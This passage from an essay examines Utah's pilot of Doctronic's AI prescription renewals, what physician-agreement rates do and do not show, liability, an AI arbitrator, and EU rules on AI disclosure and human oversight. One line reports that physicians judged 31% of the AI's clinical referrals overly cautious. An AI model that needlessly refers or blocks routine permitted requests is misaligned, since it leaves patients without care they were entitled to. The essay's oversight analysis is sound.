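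Published accounts of the stages also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second stage. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the first threshold as 250 requests for each group of medicines, not 250 patients in total. The contract allows the state to amend the plan in writing, which might explain these differences. The differences matter because 1,000 reviews that found no harm would rule out a harm rate above about 0.3%, while 100 would rule out only one above 3%.

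### What physician agreement measured

The contract lists agreement between the AI and physicians as a benchmark but does not appear to set a required level. Fierce Healthcare reports the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's referrals for clinical reasons overly cautious.

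If these percentages cover all requests, the AI and the first physician agreed on about 85% of them. A system that renewed every prescription would have agreed with the physician on about 74%. The AI therefore did more than approve everything, but its performance looks less impressive in this comparison than it does from the 97% figure alone.

The second physician saw only the cases in which the first had doubts, so the second review could raise the approval rate from 91% to 97% but could not lower it. A second physician who saw every case might also have objected to some renewals that the first approved. If two physicians each independently approved 91% of renewals, 99% would be approved by at least one physician, but only 83% by both. The approval rate for the same AI would therefore differ by 16 points depending on whether a renewal needed one approval or two.

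None of this tests indistinguishability or equal trust, because the physicians knew they were reviewing an AI, worked for its developer, and didn't review other physicians' renewals for comparison. The AI did as well as a colleague if physicians approve 91% of their colleagues' renewals, but much worse if they approve 99%. The MYCIN study made that comparison in the 1970s, and Doctronic could do the same by mixing physicians' renewals with the AI's and leaving both unlabeled. The state has begun an independent review of the results.

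Physicians' renewals may also be a poor standard. Doctronic noted in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If the reviewers have the same habit, a careless renewal will look normal to them. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing medicines without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In April, 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately.

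The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce invited the board to examine the rates of agreement between physicians and the AI as more data arrived. The American College of Physicians objected in June that these rates alone do not establish that the AI is safe to use independently. The objection is right, because agreement does not show that the physicians were correct or that the AI will do as well with other patients.

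There is still little evidence from outcomes. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and only minor or moderate risks when the AI and physicians disagreed. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

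By September, Doctronic had received 2,317 requests, and the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them, according to state data reported by the Utah broadcaster KUER and cited in Nonalgorithmic. The company says there have been no adverse events. Even if it noticed every harm, fewer than 600 renewals without one would still be consistent with a harm rate of about one in 200. The low completion rate is partly reassuring, since it may mean that the AI refers difficult cases, but it also means that the results may not apply to the requests the AI didn't complete.

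Missing information could matter here as it did in the emergency room. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. The office compared the AI's information with what clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription, which is a fair way to judge whether the AI meets current practice. Alur and colleagues' test could add to this comparison by checking whether physicians who have the full record can tell which of two patients with identical answers will do badly. If they can, the record would be worth requiring.

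### Who is responsible when a renewal goes wrong

The earlier argument from licensing depends on decision-makers having something to lose if they decide recklessly. Utah's contract with Doctronic removes part of that risk. As long as the company complies, the state will not enforce certain professional rules against it, or against a physician whose only role is to be named as the prescriber. Injured patients can still sue, and the state can cancel the agreement at any time.

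In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) quotes Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, who compares the arrangement to giving a medical licence to something that is not human. Bressman and other experts accept the idea of AI prescribing but want standards as rigorous as those for doctors. When the article appeared in July, five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme. The state has since formed a joint working group with the medical board.

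Utah published a draft law on 24 November 2026 that would set more general rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that review would count as meaningful only if a clinician reviewed the specific decision before it reached the patient and had the power to change it. Reviewing only a sample, reviewing decisions afterwards, or reviewing without enough time to judge would not count. By that definition, Doctronic's second and third stages have no meaningful review.

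The draft would still allow such systems under a temporary agreement with the state, but no agreement could waive liability for malpractice. Anyone who controlled a system that acted before a clinician's review could face a malpractice claim, just as a health-care provider would, and a patient could recover the full amount from any one of those parties. That would give developers and hospitals a financial reason to look for rare errors that a test had missed.

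Liability can also distort the evidence physicians provide. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment from Brown University in which 652 adults considered a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient, and when an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did. A physician who fears that reaction may approve an AI's recommendation despite doubts, which would raise agreement rates without the AI being any better. Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false alarms lowered support for the patient to 48.8%, so publishing a system's error rate might make it safer for physicians to disagree with it.

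Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that in October Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

The American Arbitration Association, which provides arbitrators for private disputes, has kept a person in charge of every decision. In November 2025 it introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely through documents. Both sides must agree to use it. The AI drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews it, changes it if necessary and issues the final version.

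This resembles the early stage that Volokh proposed for AI judges. The AI only needs to be good enough to help an arbitrator, which is a much lower standard than replacing one. If arbitrators rarely changed its drafts, that would be encouraging but ambiguous, because they may accept a well-written draft without checking it closely. The association could test for this by sometimes having an arbitrator decide the case before seeing the AI's draft.

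### Disclosure and human oversight

Both the Utah service and the arbitration service tell people they are dealing with an AI. Doctronic's users must acknowledge this before requesting a renewal, and pharmacists see that an AI issued the prescription. A blinded test hides from evaluators which plans came from an AI, but this is compatible with disclosure in use, since clinicians can agree to judge unlabelled plans in a study without anyone deceiving a patient.

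European law requires disclosure and oversight for some uses of AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless it is obvious. The act also classes some uses as high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients and some uses in courts and arbitration. It excludes systems used solely for military purposes, so battlefield triage can fall outside it.

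Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it, and they must be aware of the danger of relying on it automatically. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as emergency triage, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. Article 22 of the EU's data-protection regulation restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

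A hospital whose AI passed a blinded test would still have to meet all of these requirements. The test could show that the AI's plans are as acceptable as a colleague's, but the law also requires someone who can recognise a bad plan and reject it. The hospital would therefore need a second experiment in which clinicians know the plan came from an AI and can overrule it. The advice should appear exactly as it will on the ward, since the type of advice affected physicians' decisions in the sepsis experiment.
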